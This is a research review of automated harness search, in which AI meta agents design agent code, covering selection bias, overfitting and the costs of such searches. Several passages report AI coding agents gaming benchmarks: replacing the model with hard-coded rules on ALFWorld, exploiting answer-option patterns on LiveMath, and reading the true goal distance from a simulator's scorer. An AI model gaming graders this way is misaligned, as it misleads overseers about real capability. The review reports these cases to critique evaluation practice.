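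Lee and colleagues also report that Meta-Harness matched OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover with "10× fewer full evaluations". The factor of ten comes from Meta-Harness passing both rivals' final scores within its first four tests, when each rival had 40. (The paper's introduction mentions 60 proposals, which would make the factor 15, but the experiment had 40.) This calculation counts each rival's whole budget, including any tests it ran after reaching its best score. If a rival's candidates got no better over time, its best one would come about halfway through on average, and the factor would be about five. Even that figure is rough, because each method ran only one search. The evidence supports a faster search on these tasks, but not a tenfold reduction in tests in general.

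### When a meta agent makes use of traces

Other experiments found a smaller benefit, or a benefit only under certain conditions. In *MESH-HARNESS*, Shang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used the same three text datasets to test a method that builds harnesses from interchangeable parts. When the meta agent wrote new parts without past traces, the average test score fell from 56.3 to 53.8, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. This method relies less on traces than Meta-Harness does, since it uses them only to write two new parts after every five tests.

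A weaker meta agent may fail to find the important line in a long trace. In an *ADIAS* experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a raw archive of code, scores, traces and diagnostic reports, much as in Meta-Harness. Its designs averaged 52.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 88.8 when the system also kept a running list of known problems and attempted repairs. With only the raw archive, it missed TextCraft's "get 1 quartz" rule, although the archive included the agents' past attempts. Self-Harness also sorts failures by cause before the model proposes a repair.

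Stronger meta agents sometimes hardly look at traces. Ursekar and colleagues tested five models as meta agents on four benchmarks, in 180 searches. The meta agent could see the result of every development task and request the full traces, but it requested them in only seven searches. Searches in which the meta agent spent a larger share of its actions reading results tended to gain less, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.75.

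This doesn't mean that reading results is a waste of time. The correlations compare different models, and the best ones happened to read the least:

| Meta agent | Average rank (1 is best) | Actions spent reading results | Actions spent editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.1 | 1% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 | 2% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1 | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.9 | 6% | 6% |

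Opus 5 may have won because it writes better code, with or without traces. Testing whether traces help it would require removing them, as Lee and colleagues did with Opus 4.6. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that a list of failed tasks was often enough to locate a fault. This is plausible for their starting harnesses, which were small and deliberately untuned. A strong programmer could find the 512-word limit, for example, by reading only the code.

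### A coding agent with no search procedure

A meta agent that can decide what to read might also be able to run the whole search. In AGL-SKILL, published in November 2026, Tsui and colleagues gave a coding agent a target agent, labelled training tasks and a budget, and asked it to raise the score without making runs much more expensive. The coding agent chose what to change, what to test and when to stop. The researchers used Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and GitHub Copilot, with up to three runs per setting. The table shows test scores averaged over the three products and three budgets ($5, $10 and $25).

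| Benchmark | Starting agent | Best published method | Unguided coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | 27.7 | 47.5 | 69.4 |
| Questions about Treasury documents (OfficeQA) | 32.2 | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 57.8 | 85.8 | 99.8 |
| Questions about web snippets (SearchQA) | 76.4 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Multiple-choice maths (LiveMath) | 26.1 | 32.8 | 64.9 |

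The unguided agents beat the best published method by 15 points on average. GEPA, one of the published methods, came second to SkillOpt on three of the five benchmarks.

Both comparisons favour the coding agents. Tsui and colleagues copied the published scores from another paper, whose starting agents scored up to 15 points higher or lower than theirs. Most of the published methods could edit only instructions, while the coding agents could rewrite the whole program, so some of the lead comes from a wider search space rather than a better search method.

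On two benchmarks, the gain came from bypassing the model. Nearly every unguided search on ALFWorld replaced the model with an ordinary program that chose each action by fixed rules. The program captured how the game works well enough to solve almost all of the 134 test games, but it would be useless for anything else. On LiveMath, most searches found patterns in the answer options that revealed some of the answers, and the final agent called the model only for the remaining questions. This raised the score without making the agent better at maths. On the other three benchmarks, the average lead over the best published method was 10 points, most of it from spreadsheets.

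The changes there were simple. Most spreadsheet agents gained a step that retries when code fails to run. The OfficeQA agents cleaned up the format of their answers and made more model calls, and the SearchQA agents presented the web snippets differently. A typical search changed two or three files and tested its edits only a few times. Errors and badly formatted answers are easy to see in a record of a run, but Tsui and colleagues didn't test the coding agents without such records.

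Spending more on a search made little difference. The $25 searches beat the $5 searches by only 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by about 0.014 when LiveMath is excluded. A quarter of the $25 searches stopped with more than a fifth of the budget unspent. Ursekar and colleagues similarly found that, among repeated searches by the same meta agent on the same benchmark, those that used twice as many output tokens did no better.

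Tsui and colleagues also tried adding procedures to the search. The table shows the average score over the five benchmarks.

| Added procedure | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.1 |
| Guide, plus separate copies of the code for rival designs | 73.6 |
| Written guide to improving agents | 72.7 |
| Accuracy first, then running cost | 70.9 |
| Guide, plus two subagents working in parallel | 68.0 |

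No procedure raised the average. The guided searches found the same solutions as the unguided ones, but less often. For example, about half of the searches that used subagents removed the model on ALFWorld. Most of the differences are within the variation between runs, so the procedures may be harmless.

### Whether structured search still adds anything

Two other studies found that structure does help. Hong and colleagues compared HarnessFlow with Meta-Harness, giving both the same coding agent, starting harnesses and budget of 15 candidates. Both methods let the coding agent read earlier code and traces. The main difference is that HarnessFlow chooses which design to revise, favoring high scores and few earlier revisions, as described in the first section. Across six benchmarks, HarnessFlow averaged 69.5 and Meta-Harness averaged 65.5.

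HarnessFlow led on all six benchmarks. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would do that only once in 32 comparisons. The size of the lead is less certain, because Hong and colleagues ran each final harness five times but report only one search per method and benchmark. If repeated searches have a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error on the average lead is about 4.5 points, slightly more than the lead. With the stronger GPT-5.4 as the target model, the lead shrank and averaged 1.9 points across three benchmarks, with Meta-Harness slightly ahead on one of them.

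Hong and colleagues also changed the selection rule on three benchmarks:

| How the search chooses a design to revise | Average score |
|---|---|
| By score only | 73.9 |
| By score and number of revisions (HarnessFlow) | 79.3 |
| By number of revisions only | 73.7 |
| The coding agent decides (Meta-Harness) | 73.4 |

With either half of the rule alone, HarnessFlow did no better than Meta-Harness. The two halves may work only in combination, since one keeps the search near good designs and the other stops it from revising the same one repeatedly. But the searches with the full rule may also have done well by chance. HarnessFlow's average best validation score had already reached 71.5 after three candidates, when there were still few designs to choose from, and the next 12 candidates added only 2.7 points. Some of the lead may also come from HarnessFlow's library of ready-made parts, since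 removing it lowered the average on three benchmarks by 1.6 points.

MESH-Harness, the method of Shang and colleagues, adds more structure. It divides a harness into slots, such as retrieval and recovery from errors, and starts with ten versions of the part for each slot. Five slots would allow 100,000 combinations. A statistical model learns from past tests how much each part seems to contribute, and the search looks for a combination h with a high value of

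U(h) = μ(h) + α σ(h)

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and α, set to 0.8, controls how much the search favours uncertain combinations. The full formula also favours rarely used parts and discourages parts similar to recent ones. Each test improves the predictions for every combination that shares a part with the tested one or has a similar part. Traces then guide the writing of new parts.

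Shang and colleagues gave MESH-Harness and Meta-Harness 40 tests each, with Opus 5 as the meta agent.

| Tasks | Meta-Harness's reference harness | Meta-Harness | MESH-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 50.0 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Maths with retrieval | 42.4 | 46.2 | 53.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 71.0 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| Science experiments (ScienceWorld) | 55.5 | 53.1 | 58.1 |

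MESH-Harness won on all four, but Meta-Harness did surprisingly badly. On text, it improved on its reference harness by less than a point, while in the original study it beat the best hand-made harness by nearly eight points on the same datasets. The target model was different, and Opus ran at medium effort instead of maximum, so both results can be correct. Still, beating a search that barely improved anything is weak evidence that structure helps.

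The comparison within MESH-Harness is more informative. When the search picked combinations at random, the text score fell from 56.3 to 48.8, so the predictions probably helped. This comparison also used a single search per version, tested three times.

### Why the results differ

The studies added structure to different things, which partly explains why their findings seem to conflict. Tsui and colleagues gave extra instructions to an agent that already controlled its whole search. The agent could test an edit on a few tasks, drop it and try another within minutes. In the other two studies, every candidate needed a full evaluation, and the number of candidates was fixed. A good rule for choosing what to test helps more when the search allows only 15 or 40 tests.

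The benchmarks also left different amounts of room for improvement. Unguided agents had already reached almost 100% on ALFWorld with $5, so no procedure could do much better there. Structure may matter more once a search has made the obvious repairs. Ursekar and colleagues started searches from weak and strong harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and on Terminal-Bench. The average gain on each benchmark was 31 points from a harness that scored zero, but only about one point from the strongest starting harness. They didn't compare search procedures, so it's unknown whether a structured search would have gained more from the strong harnesses.

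The meta agent's ability probably matters too. The running list of problems in *ADIAS* greatly helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did well in AGL-SKILL without one. Similarly, in a study by Hui Xue and Fan Yang that Tsui and colleagues cite, a frontier model that devised its own improvement loop matched or beat SkillOpt and GEPA, but a mid-range model did not. MESH-Harness is a possible exception, since it beat Meta-Harness when both used Opus 5 as the meta agent, but no one has compared it with an Opus 5 free to run its own search on the same budget.

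## Choosing a winner from noisy scores

A search has to identify good designs as well as propose them. Because scores are noisy, the highest-scoring design may not be the best, and its score is usually higher than its true performance.

### Thirty equal designs

Suppose a meta agent writes 30 designs that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the search tests each one on 128 questions, as Hu and colleagues did on three of their benchmarks. A single score then has a standard error of

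√(0.5 × 0.5 / 128) = 4.4 percentage points

The expected maximum of 30 independent scores is 2.04 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 59% on average. A hand-made agent with a true accuracy of 50% is scored only once, so its score averages 50%. The search therefore seems to beat it by 9 points, even though the winner's true accuracy is no higher.

This overestimate is called selection bias. A separate test set exposes it, because the winner's luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to new ones. On 800 test questions, the winner would score about 50%, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

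But a test set doesn't recover a better design that the search passed over. Let the true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner now scores about 60% on average, but only a small part of its lead over the average design is real:

2² / (2² + 4.4²) = 17%

The winner's true accuracy is therefore about 51.7%, while the best of the 30 designs has a true accuracy of about 54.1%. The test set gives an accurate estimate for the winner, but the better design stays in the archive with an unremarkable score. Testing all 30 designs and picking the highest scorer would only turn the test set into a second validation set. Increasing the number of validation questions to 512 would help, raising the winner's true accuracy to 52.7%.

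The bias is smaller when designs make similar mistakes, because a question that is too hard for all of them doesn't affect which one wins. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured this bias in AutoML, which automates the choice of conventional machine-learning models. Picking a model by its test score instead of its validation score inflated accuracy by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 points with 80, about a fifth of a standard theoretical bound.

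The gap between the winner's score and its accuracy on new questions can be much larger when language models do the tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher. After the last round, the score on the 16 questions used for selection was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 new questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the task was sorting bank customers' queries, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, while accuracy on new questions fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

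Larger selection sets sometimes led to better instructions too. When the task was sorting questions by type, the gain on new questions rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model, but on school maths the gain hardly changed. For the prompt optimizer GEPA, the size of the validation set made little difference to the real gain, probably because shorter tests left room for more candidates. With the same number of model calls, GEPA collected 91 candidates using 16 validation questions and nine using 256. A short, noisy test can therefore be reasonable for searching, as long as nobody reports its scores as results.

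### Three searches and a majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues examined the problem in agent design. They compared three ways of designing agents for AIME, an American maths competition with 30 questions a year. Each agent used GPT-4.1-nano and could call it at most ten times per question.

| Method | Meta agent | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | GPT-4o | 30 iterations, with up to 90 evaluations including repairs |
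| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | About 60 |
| Independent sampling | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 |

Each design's validation score came from 90 answers, three to each of the 2024 questions. For the test, each design answered the 2025 questions, again three times each. For comparison, Gideoni and colleagues wrote a plain majority vote over five or ten answers. They took ShinkaEvolve's scores from its developers' paper.

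All three winning designs scored more than 10 points lower on the test than on validation. The majority vote dropped by only about 5 points, and it beat every searched design on the test.

The 2025 questions were probably harder, and GPT-4.1-nano's training data may include the 2024 ones. But those differences also affect the majority vote, so they probably explain only about half of the drop. Selection bias could explain the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes more than 60 runs per question to reduce the standard deviation of an AIME score to half a point. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 points with three runs, so the best of 50 equally good designs would score about 5 points too high by chance.

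Gideoni and colleagues then ran the chosen designs ten times on every question. The designs' validation scores were lower than the searches had recorded, as expected from selection bias. Independent sampling, which had seemed the best of the three methods, lost its lead over ShinkaEvolve. In a comparison of single runs, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

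The experiment covers one small model and one kind of task. Voting works well when answers are short and easy to count, so it may be a harder baseline to beat in maths than in writing or programming.

### Testing the leaders again

Gideoni and colleagues address this with a staged test they call an evaluation cascade. Every design gets a short test, and only the best 20% get a longer one. With 50 designs, for example, running each through the questions three times and the top ten another ten times takes 250 passes, compared with 500 for testing every design ten times.

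One way to choose among the leading designs is to estimate how likely a single run of each is to beat a single run of every rival. This limits the influence of rare, lucky runs. For example, suppose one agent always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The second has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses nine times out of ten. The rule therefore favours the first, though someone who cares only about average accuracy should prefer the second.

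With these changes, independent sampling found a design that beat every design chosen without them, so the earlier selection had apparently passed over better candidates. But the new winner only did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which takes a few lines of code. Gideoni and colleagues report this result only for independent sampling, so it's unknown whether the other two searches also produced better designs than the ones selected.

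They recommend at least 300 answers for a final test, which for AIME means ten runs of the 30 questions. Repeated runs average out the model's randomness, but a researcher needs more questions, rather than more runs, to tell how an agent would do on questions outside the test.

To be useful, a second test also has to add information. Hu and Tang tried a rule that picks a winner on half of the selection questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. By the end, searches using this rule had gained an average of 1.6 points less than searches that accepted every apparent improvement, though the difference could be due to chance. The rule split the existing questions instead of adding new ones, so each decision relied on half as many.

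A very short test may be almost useless for finding better candidates, even when they exist. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested 100 sets of written instructions on ten command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with 16 runs per task. Picking the best set for each task would make the success rate about 3.4 points higher than luck alone would make it appear. In a separate test on 11 tasks, common selection rules given one or two runs per candidate picked the better of two candidates only about half the time.

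### When a design fits only the search tasks

A design can also overfit, which means it scores well on the search tasks for reasons that don't apply to other tasks. Running the design again helps distinguish overfitting from noise. If its score drops on the same tasks, the first score was partly luck. If its score holds up on those tasks but drops on new tasks by more than the baseline's does, the design has overfit.

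Zhou and colleagues ran both tests after adapting Meta Agent Search to improve SmartWay, a published agent that follows written directions through simulated buildings. Over three fresh runs on the search episodes, the chosen design's success rate was 4.0 percentage points higher than SmartWay's. On new episodes, it was 9.0 points lower (18.7% versus 27.7%). The gain was small enough to be luck, but the loss has a 95% interval of 3 to 15 points. Most of the loss came from adding a vote over three model calls, a technique much like the one that won on AIME.

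Other gains in the same study persisted on new episodes. Three search methods each improved MapGPT, another navigation agent, by 5.1 to 6.6 points, and none of the intervals around those gains includes zero.

### How RRSI limits the search

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, published in September 2026, designed a search to reduce both noise and overfitting. RRSI may change any part of a harness, but it limits how much a candidate can change at once. In round t of T, a candidate may contain at most

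b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × [1 + cos(πt/T)] / 2

edits, rounded to a whole number. In the coding search, the limit falls from four edits to one over 20 rounds. Early candidates can combine several changes that only work together, while late ones make it clear which edit caused a change in score. The meta agent also sees a record of every edit tested so far and its result, so it can avoid repeating failed ideas.

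A candidate then has to pass several checks:

- Before any test, a second model reads the code changes and rejects task names, answers and other details specific to the search tasks.
- The score may not be lower than the best so far by more than a noise margin. Xia and colleagues set this margin by testing the unchanged harness repeatedly. In the coding search, it's three successes out of 178 runs.
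- A higher score has to justify its cost. In the coding search, a candidate with seven more successes may use up to 185% more tokens.
- If the gain is within the noise margin, the candidate needs another advantage, such as lower cost or a new kind of component.

RRSI also marks parts of the harness for removal if recent edits to them haven't raised the score.

The largest gain on tasks used in the search was 14.1 points, from 64.6 to 78.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, which the search never used. The largest gain on an unused benchmark was 4.7 points, on JobBench's office tasks. It came from a search on legal tasks, where the score rose by only 1.1 points, from an already high 89.4.

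For the legal search, Xia and colleagues also ran four rival methods with the same starting harness and number of candidates. Claude Opus 4.8 was the target model. The last column is the average over JobBench and two other collections of professional tasks.

| Method | Search tasks | New legal tasks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
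| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| Test-Time Harness Evolution | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| RRSI without its constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

On new legal tasks, all the searches improved on the starting harness by similar amounts. They differed only on the other benchmarks, where RRSI gained 3.9 points and none of the other searches gained even one point. Those other searches had adapted to the type of work and how it was graded more than to individual tasks. Meta-Harness's final harness included a 730-word working method that restated how the legal benchmark grades documents. Test-Time Harness Evolution added about 8,500 words of instructions, including two sections that apply only to documents with marked-up changes. RRSI accepted four of 32 candidate edits, and most of those four check that the finished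 document is complete.

Whether the rivals' results count as overfitting depends on the harness's purpose. Meta-Harness tied with RRSI on the new legal tasks, so a law firm would have done equally well with either. RRSI is the better choice for someone who wants a general office agent.

It's unclear which of RRSI's rules matter most. Without the limits on proposals, the average on other benchmarks fell to 41.9, and without the rules for accepting candidates it fell to 41.0. The check for task-specific content may have done little in the coding search, where it rejected only one of 38 candidates, because the meta agent had described its change incorrectly. Xia and colleagues repeated all their searches once, and the average on the other office benchmarks was 43.7 the second time. They report no repeats for the rivals.

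### Gains that come from the grading

Large gains are hard to explain by noise, but they can come from faults in a benchmark, like the answer patterns that coding agents exploited on LiveMath. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains reported for evolved prompts and instructions on 12 benchmarks. They looked for the one-sentence rule most responsible for each gain and added only that rule to the starting agent. In the median case, the rule reproduced 90% of the gain. Many of these rules matched a quirk of the grading, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

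A separate test set doesn't reveal such a fault if it uses the same grader. It can also fail to show that an agent is using information it shouldn't have. One navigation agent in Zhou and colleagues' experiments scored well because its new code read the true distance to the goal from the simulator's scoring program. The agent could have read that distance in new simulated episodes too, but a robot in a real building couldn't. Zhou and colleagues excluded the design from their claims about usable agents.

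### One search is one sample

Two searches with the same method and settings can produce harnesses of different quality. Zeng and colleagues measured this over 1,030 searches, with seven methods and four benchmarks. They separated the noise in testing one finished harness (standard deviation σ) from the real differences between harnesses produced by repeated searches (standard deviation τ). Across their experiments, σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3 points.

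If one method truly leads another by Δ points, the number of searches needed per method for an 80% chance of detecting the lead is about

N = 15.7 × (τ² + σ²) / Δ²

In a survey of 171 results from nine papers, Zeng and colleagues found a median lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competitor. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one search. Detecting a lead of that size would take about five searches per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, running one search per method would identify the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

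The formula applies to comparisons between search methods. τ doesn't matter when comparing two finished harnesses, because a researcher only has to test those two often enough to see which is better. A single search can therefore provide strong evidence that it found a better harness, but only weak evidence that another search would find one too.

Repeated searches may converge on similar ideas. When Zhou and colleagues ran three of their searches twice more, the lists of attempted edits overlapped by more than 75%, though the searches tried them in a different order. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* calls its search "highly stochastic" and recommends several independent searches over one long one, because they explore more varied designs. The study ran three searches for each combination of task and model and kept the harness with the best validation score. This is a sound way to find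 a good harness, as long as the reported effort includes all three searches.

### What to require of a claimed win

A claim that a short search beat human design can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This harness beats a hand-made one on tasks of this kind | Both harnesses run on the same new tasks, with a margin of error smaller than the lead |
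| It's also better on related kinds of work | Results on other benchmarks with different graders |
| The search method reliably finds such harnesses | Several complete searches, including the failures |
| The search beats human designers | A hand-made harness tuned on the same validation tasks, with the same number of model calls per task |

The margin of error for the first claim depends on how often the two harnesses get different results. If exactly one harness succeeds on a fraction d of the n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). With 100 test tasks and different results on 20 of them, the 95% margin is about 9 points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 850 tasks.

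The last row is the one studies most often omit. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on harness search didn't compare the search with simpler uses of the same feedback and computation, such as repeated attempts. A majority vote is an easy baseline to include, and it would have changed the conclusion on AIME.

Some results meet much of this standard. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* used separate tasks for training, validation and the final test, and averaged scores over three test runs. Gemma's gain of 94 points on the sensor-data task is far too large for selection bias to explain. But the search started from a generic harness, and no engineer tried to improve that harness with the same 20 validation tasks and $20 budget.

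## What a search costs and when it pays

A search pays off only if the new agent saves or earns more than the search costs. The total cost includes the meta agent's work, the tests of its designs, and running the final agent. The first two are one-time costs, while the third grows with every task.

### Where the money goes

Hu and colleagues paid about $500 in OpenAI fees for a run of Meta Agent Search on ARC and about $300 for a run on each of their other benchmarks. Most of this went to GPT-3.5 calls during testing, because each search involved only 25 or 30 designs but thousands of task runs.

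In some 2026 searches, the meta agent costs more than the tests. The table breaks down the spending in the unguided $10 searches by Tsui and colleagues, averaged over three coding products.

| Benchmark | Meta agent | Tests during the search | Running the final agent on 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | $5.80 | $3.96 | $1.68 |
| OfficeQA | $6.48 | $3.47 | $2.04 |
| ALFWorld | $9.11 | $0.64 | $0.00 |
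| SearchQA | $5.12 | $3.83 | $0.17 |
| LiveMath | $5.43 | $3.89 | $0.98 |

The meta agent accounted for about two-thirds of the search cost. It ran on models that cost far more per token than the target model, and it could test an edit on just a few tasks. On ALFWorld, the tests cost almost nothing because most of the agents ended up making no model calls.

In the searches by Shang and colleagues, the meta agent probably accounted for an even larger share of the cost. Their Meta-Harness search on text classification cost $63, and testing its final harness cost 17 cents. If each of the 40 candidate evaluations also cost 17 cents, the evaluations cost about $7 in total, and nearly all the rest went to the meta agent, Opus 5.

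Evaluation still accounts for most of the cost when the target model is expensive and the tasks are long. *AutoSaddler* used Claude Opus 4.6 both to propose candidates and to run them on GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as booking cabs and managing calendars. With Meta-Harness, proposing a candidate cost $12.65 and used about 3.8 million input tokens, most of them cached. Testing that candidate on all 140 tasks used about 77 million.

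In such a search, spending more on each proposal can reduce total spending. AutoSaddler's own method cost $14.56 per proposal, but it first tried each proposal on six tasks and ran the 65-task development set only if the score improved. It reached 67.7% on that set after 391 task runs, while Meta-Harness peaked at 61.5% after 1,400. Selection bias probably inflates both scores somewhat.

Testing can also become more expensive as a search progresses, because better designs often make more model calls. *HGM-Dual* (2026) estimates that 1,000 test runs of an optimised planning agent can cost hundreds of dollars, even with GPT-5.4-mini as the target model. To save money, Meta Agent Search and GEPA were limited to 1,000 test runs each in its experiments, and only HGM-Dual and closely related methods were given 4,000-run searches. High testing costs can therefore weaken a study's comparisons between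 methods.

### The break-even point

Suppose a search costs S dollars, including all proposals and tests. The old agent solves a share a₀ of its tasks and costs c₀ per task. The new agent solves a₁ and costs c₁. After n tasks, the new agent has cost S + n·c₁ in total and given n·a₁ correct answers. Its cost per correct answer equals the old agent's when

(S + n·c₁) / (n·a₁) = c₀ / a₀

Solving for n gives the break-even number of tasks:

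n = S / (c₀·a₁/a₀ − c₁)

By this measure, a search pays only if accuracy rises by a larger percentage than the running cost. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. An agent that is 20% more accurate but 30% more expensive to run never breaks even, however cheap the search was.

A business may care more about what a correct answer is worth. If each one is worth v dollars, the new agent brings in an extra v(a₁ − a₀) per task and costs an extra c₁ − c₀. The break-even number is then

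n = S / [v(a₁ − a₀) − (c₁ − c₀)]

The two formulas agree when v = c₀/a₀. Comparing agents by cost per correct answer therefore means assuming that a correct answer is worth exactly what it costs to produce one with the old agent, which can be a cent or two with a cheap model.

In a hypothetical example, a search costs $300. The old agent solves 60% of its tasks at 1 cent each, and the new one solves 72%. The table shows the break-even number for two possible running costs of the new agent.

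| Value of a correct answer | New agent costs 1.1 cents per task | New agent costs 3 cents per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 cents (the old agent's cost per correct answer) | 300,000 | Never |
| 10 cents | 27,300 | Never |
| $1 | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| $10 | 250 | 254 |

The same 3-cent agent never recovers the cost of its search if a correct answer is worth 10 cents, but recovers it after 254 tasks if a correct answer is worth $10. When correct answers are worth that much, the running cost hardly matters, and the break-even point depends mainly on the price of the search and the gain in accuracy. If the true gain were 2 points instead of 12, with the rest due to selection bias, then at $1 per correct answer the 1.1-cent agent would need about 15,800 tasks to break even, and the 3-cent agent would never break even.

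The value v should include any harm that a wrong answer would have caused. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) treats one such harm separately, the false pass, which is a failure accepted as a success. On high-risk tasks, one harness lowered the rate of verified successes by 4.1 points but cut the rate of false passes by 49.8 points. This harness is worth using if preventing a false pass is worth at least 0.27 when a verified success is worth 1, or at least 1.84 when a verified success is worth 20.

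### The 15,000-example result

El and colleagues applied the cost-per-correct-answer measure to their replication of Meta Agent Search. The only searches that ever broke even were those in which GPT-4o wasn't shown past designs, and they did so on only two of the four datasets. The third column below shows how much more the new agent could cost per question than the hand-made agent and still eventually break even, based on average test scores.

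| Dataset | Test score, hand-made and designed agent | Largest affordable rise in running cost | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8, 72.6 | 12% | About 15,000 questions |
| Multi-task (MMLU) | 62.8, 67.8 | 8% | About 15,000 questions |
| Maths (MGSM) | 38.4, 51.8 | 35% | Never |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0, 31.3 | 4% | Never |

The automatically designed agents cost more to run on average than the hand-made ones. In maths, the designed agent gave 35% more correct answers but never broke even, which implies that its running cost rose by more than 35%. Showing GPT-4o every past design raised costs further, because each new proposal had a longer prompt and the resulting agents were the most expensive to run.

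Whether a search pays for itself depends heavily on how its benefit is measured. El and colleagues note that their analysis best suits tasks with a reliable way to check answers. If a program can recognise a correct answer, a user can keep trying until one appears, so the relevant measure is the cost per correct answer. Someone who gets a single answer to a maths question and can't check it may be willing to pay much more for higher accuracy. If a correct answer is worth $1 to them, the gain of 13.4 percentage points in maths is worth 13.4 cents per question. The new agent's extra running cost was probably lower than that, since Hu and colleagues' entire $300 bill for a maths search comes to less than 8 cents per task run.

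El and colleagues also set the design cost of the hand-made agents to zero. This is reasonable for someone who copies a published recipe, but not for a company that would otherwise pay an engineer to build a harness. If the engineer's work costs D dollars, S − D replaces S in both formulas. At a hypothetical $75 an hour, a $300 search costs as much as four hours of work. If an engineer needed longer than that to build an equally good agent, the search would be cheaper from the first task.

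A search also needs people to collect tasks with known answers, write the scoring code and check the result. Researchers may lose track of part of the model bill. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) gives no full break-even estimate because its logs don't include token use for 2,028 requests or for the AI agents that helped run the research.

El and colleagues' experiments used GPT-3.5 as the target, and model prices have changed a lot since then. Hu and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4o-mini was better than GPT-3.5 at less than a third of the price. If all model prices fell to a third, the break-even number based on cost per correct answer would stay the same, because S, c₀ and c₁ would all shrink by the same factor. The break-even number based on a fixed dollar value per correct answer would fall. At $1 per correct answer, the 1.1-cent agent in the invented example would need about 840 tasks to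 break even instead of 2,500.

The estimate of 15,000 is also imprecise. Its denominator is a small difference between two costs, so a small error in accuracy can change the estimate a lot. On DROP, the test scores of the three winning agents had a spread of 7.8 points, as large as the average gain.

### When the new agent is cheaper to run

Some later searches found agents that cost less to run than hand-made ones. The table shows the results Hong and colleagues report for HarnessFlow with GPT-5.4-mini as the target. The costs exclude the search. The last column leaves out BrowseComp-Plus, a web-research benchmark whose much higher cost per task dominates the average.

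| Harness | Average score | Cost per task | Cost per task without BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 58.6 | $0.451 | $0.083 |
| OpenHands | 62.6 | $0.398 | $0.205 |
| Claude Code | 61.7 | $0.446 | $0.246 |
| Hermes | 64.3 | $0.555 | $0.365 |
| Codex | 64.8 | $0.561 | $0.267 |
| Meta-Harness | 65.5 | $0.351 | $0.091 |
| HarnessFlow | 69.5 | $0.232 | $0.089 |

HarnessFlow's agents cost less than half as much per task as the four hand-engineered products when BrowseComp-Plus is left out, and they scored higher. Compared with the simple harnesses the search started from, they saved money mainly on BrowseComp-Plus, where the cost fell from $2.29 to $0.95 per task. On the other five benchmarks, they cost about the same as the starting harnesses and were more accurate.

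The products are built for many kinds of work, so a harness fitted to one benchmark has an advantage in cost as well as accuracy. Hong and colleagues also price all input tokens at the full rate. The discount for cached input would lower every cost figure, most of all for harnesses that keep resending the same text.

Each search made about 7,500 task runs at $0.232 each, which comes to about $1,740 per benchmark, excluding the cost of the coding agent that wrote the designs. A user who would otherwise run Codex saves 33 cents per task, so the search pays for itself after roughly 5,300 tasks. Compared with OpenHands, the cheapest product, it takes roughly 10,500 tasks. Both numbers would be lower if the estimate also assigned a value to the higher accuracy.

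Search does not reliably lower an agent's running costs. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four search methods on two starting harnesses and two benchmarks, one on banking customer service and one on command-line tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the target model. Of the 16 resulting agents, 11 had a higher average success rate than their starting harness, but eight of those also cost more per attempt. The three that cost less were all for command-line tasks and came from MiniSWE, whose source code the search could edit. With the other harness, Codex, the search could change only the outer layers, such as prompts and settings.

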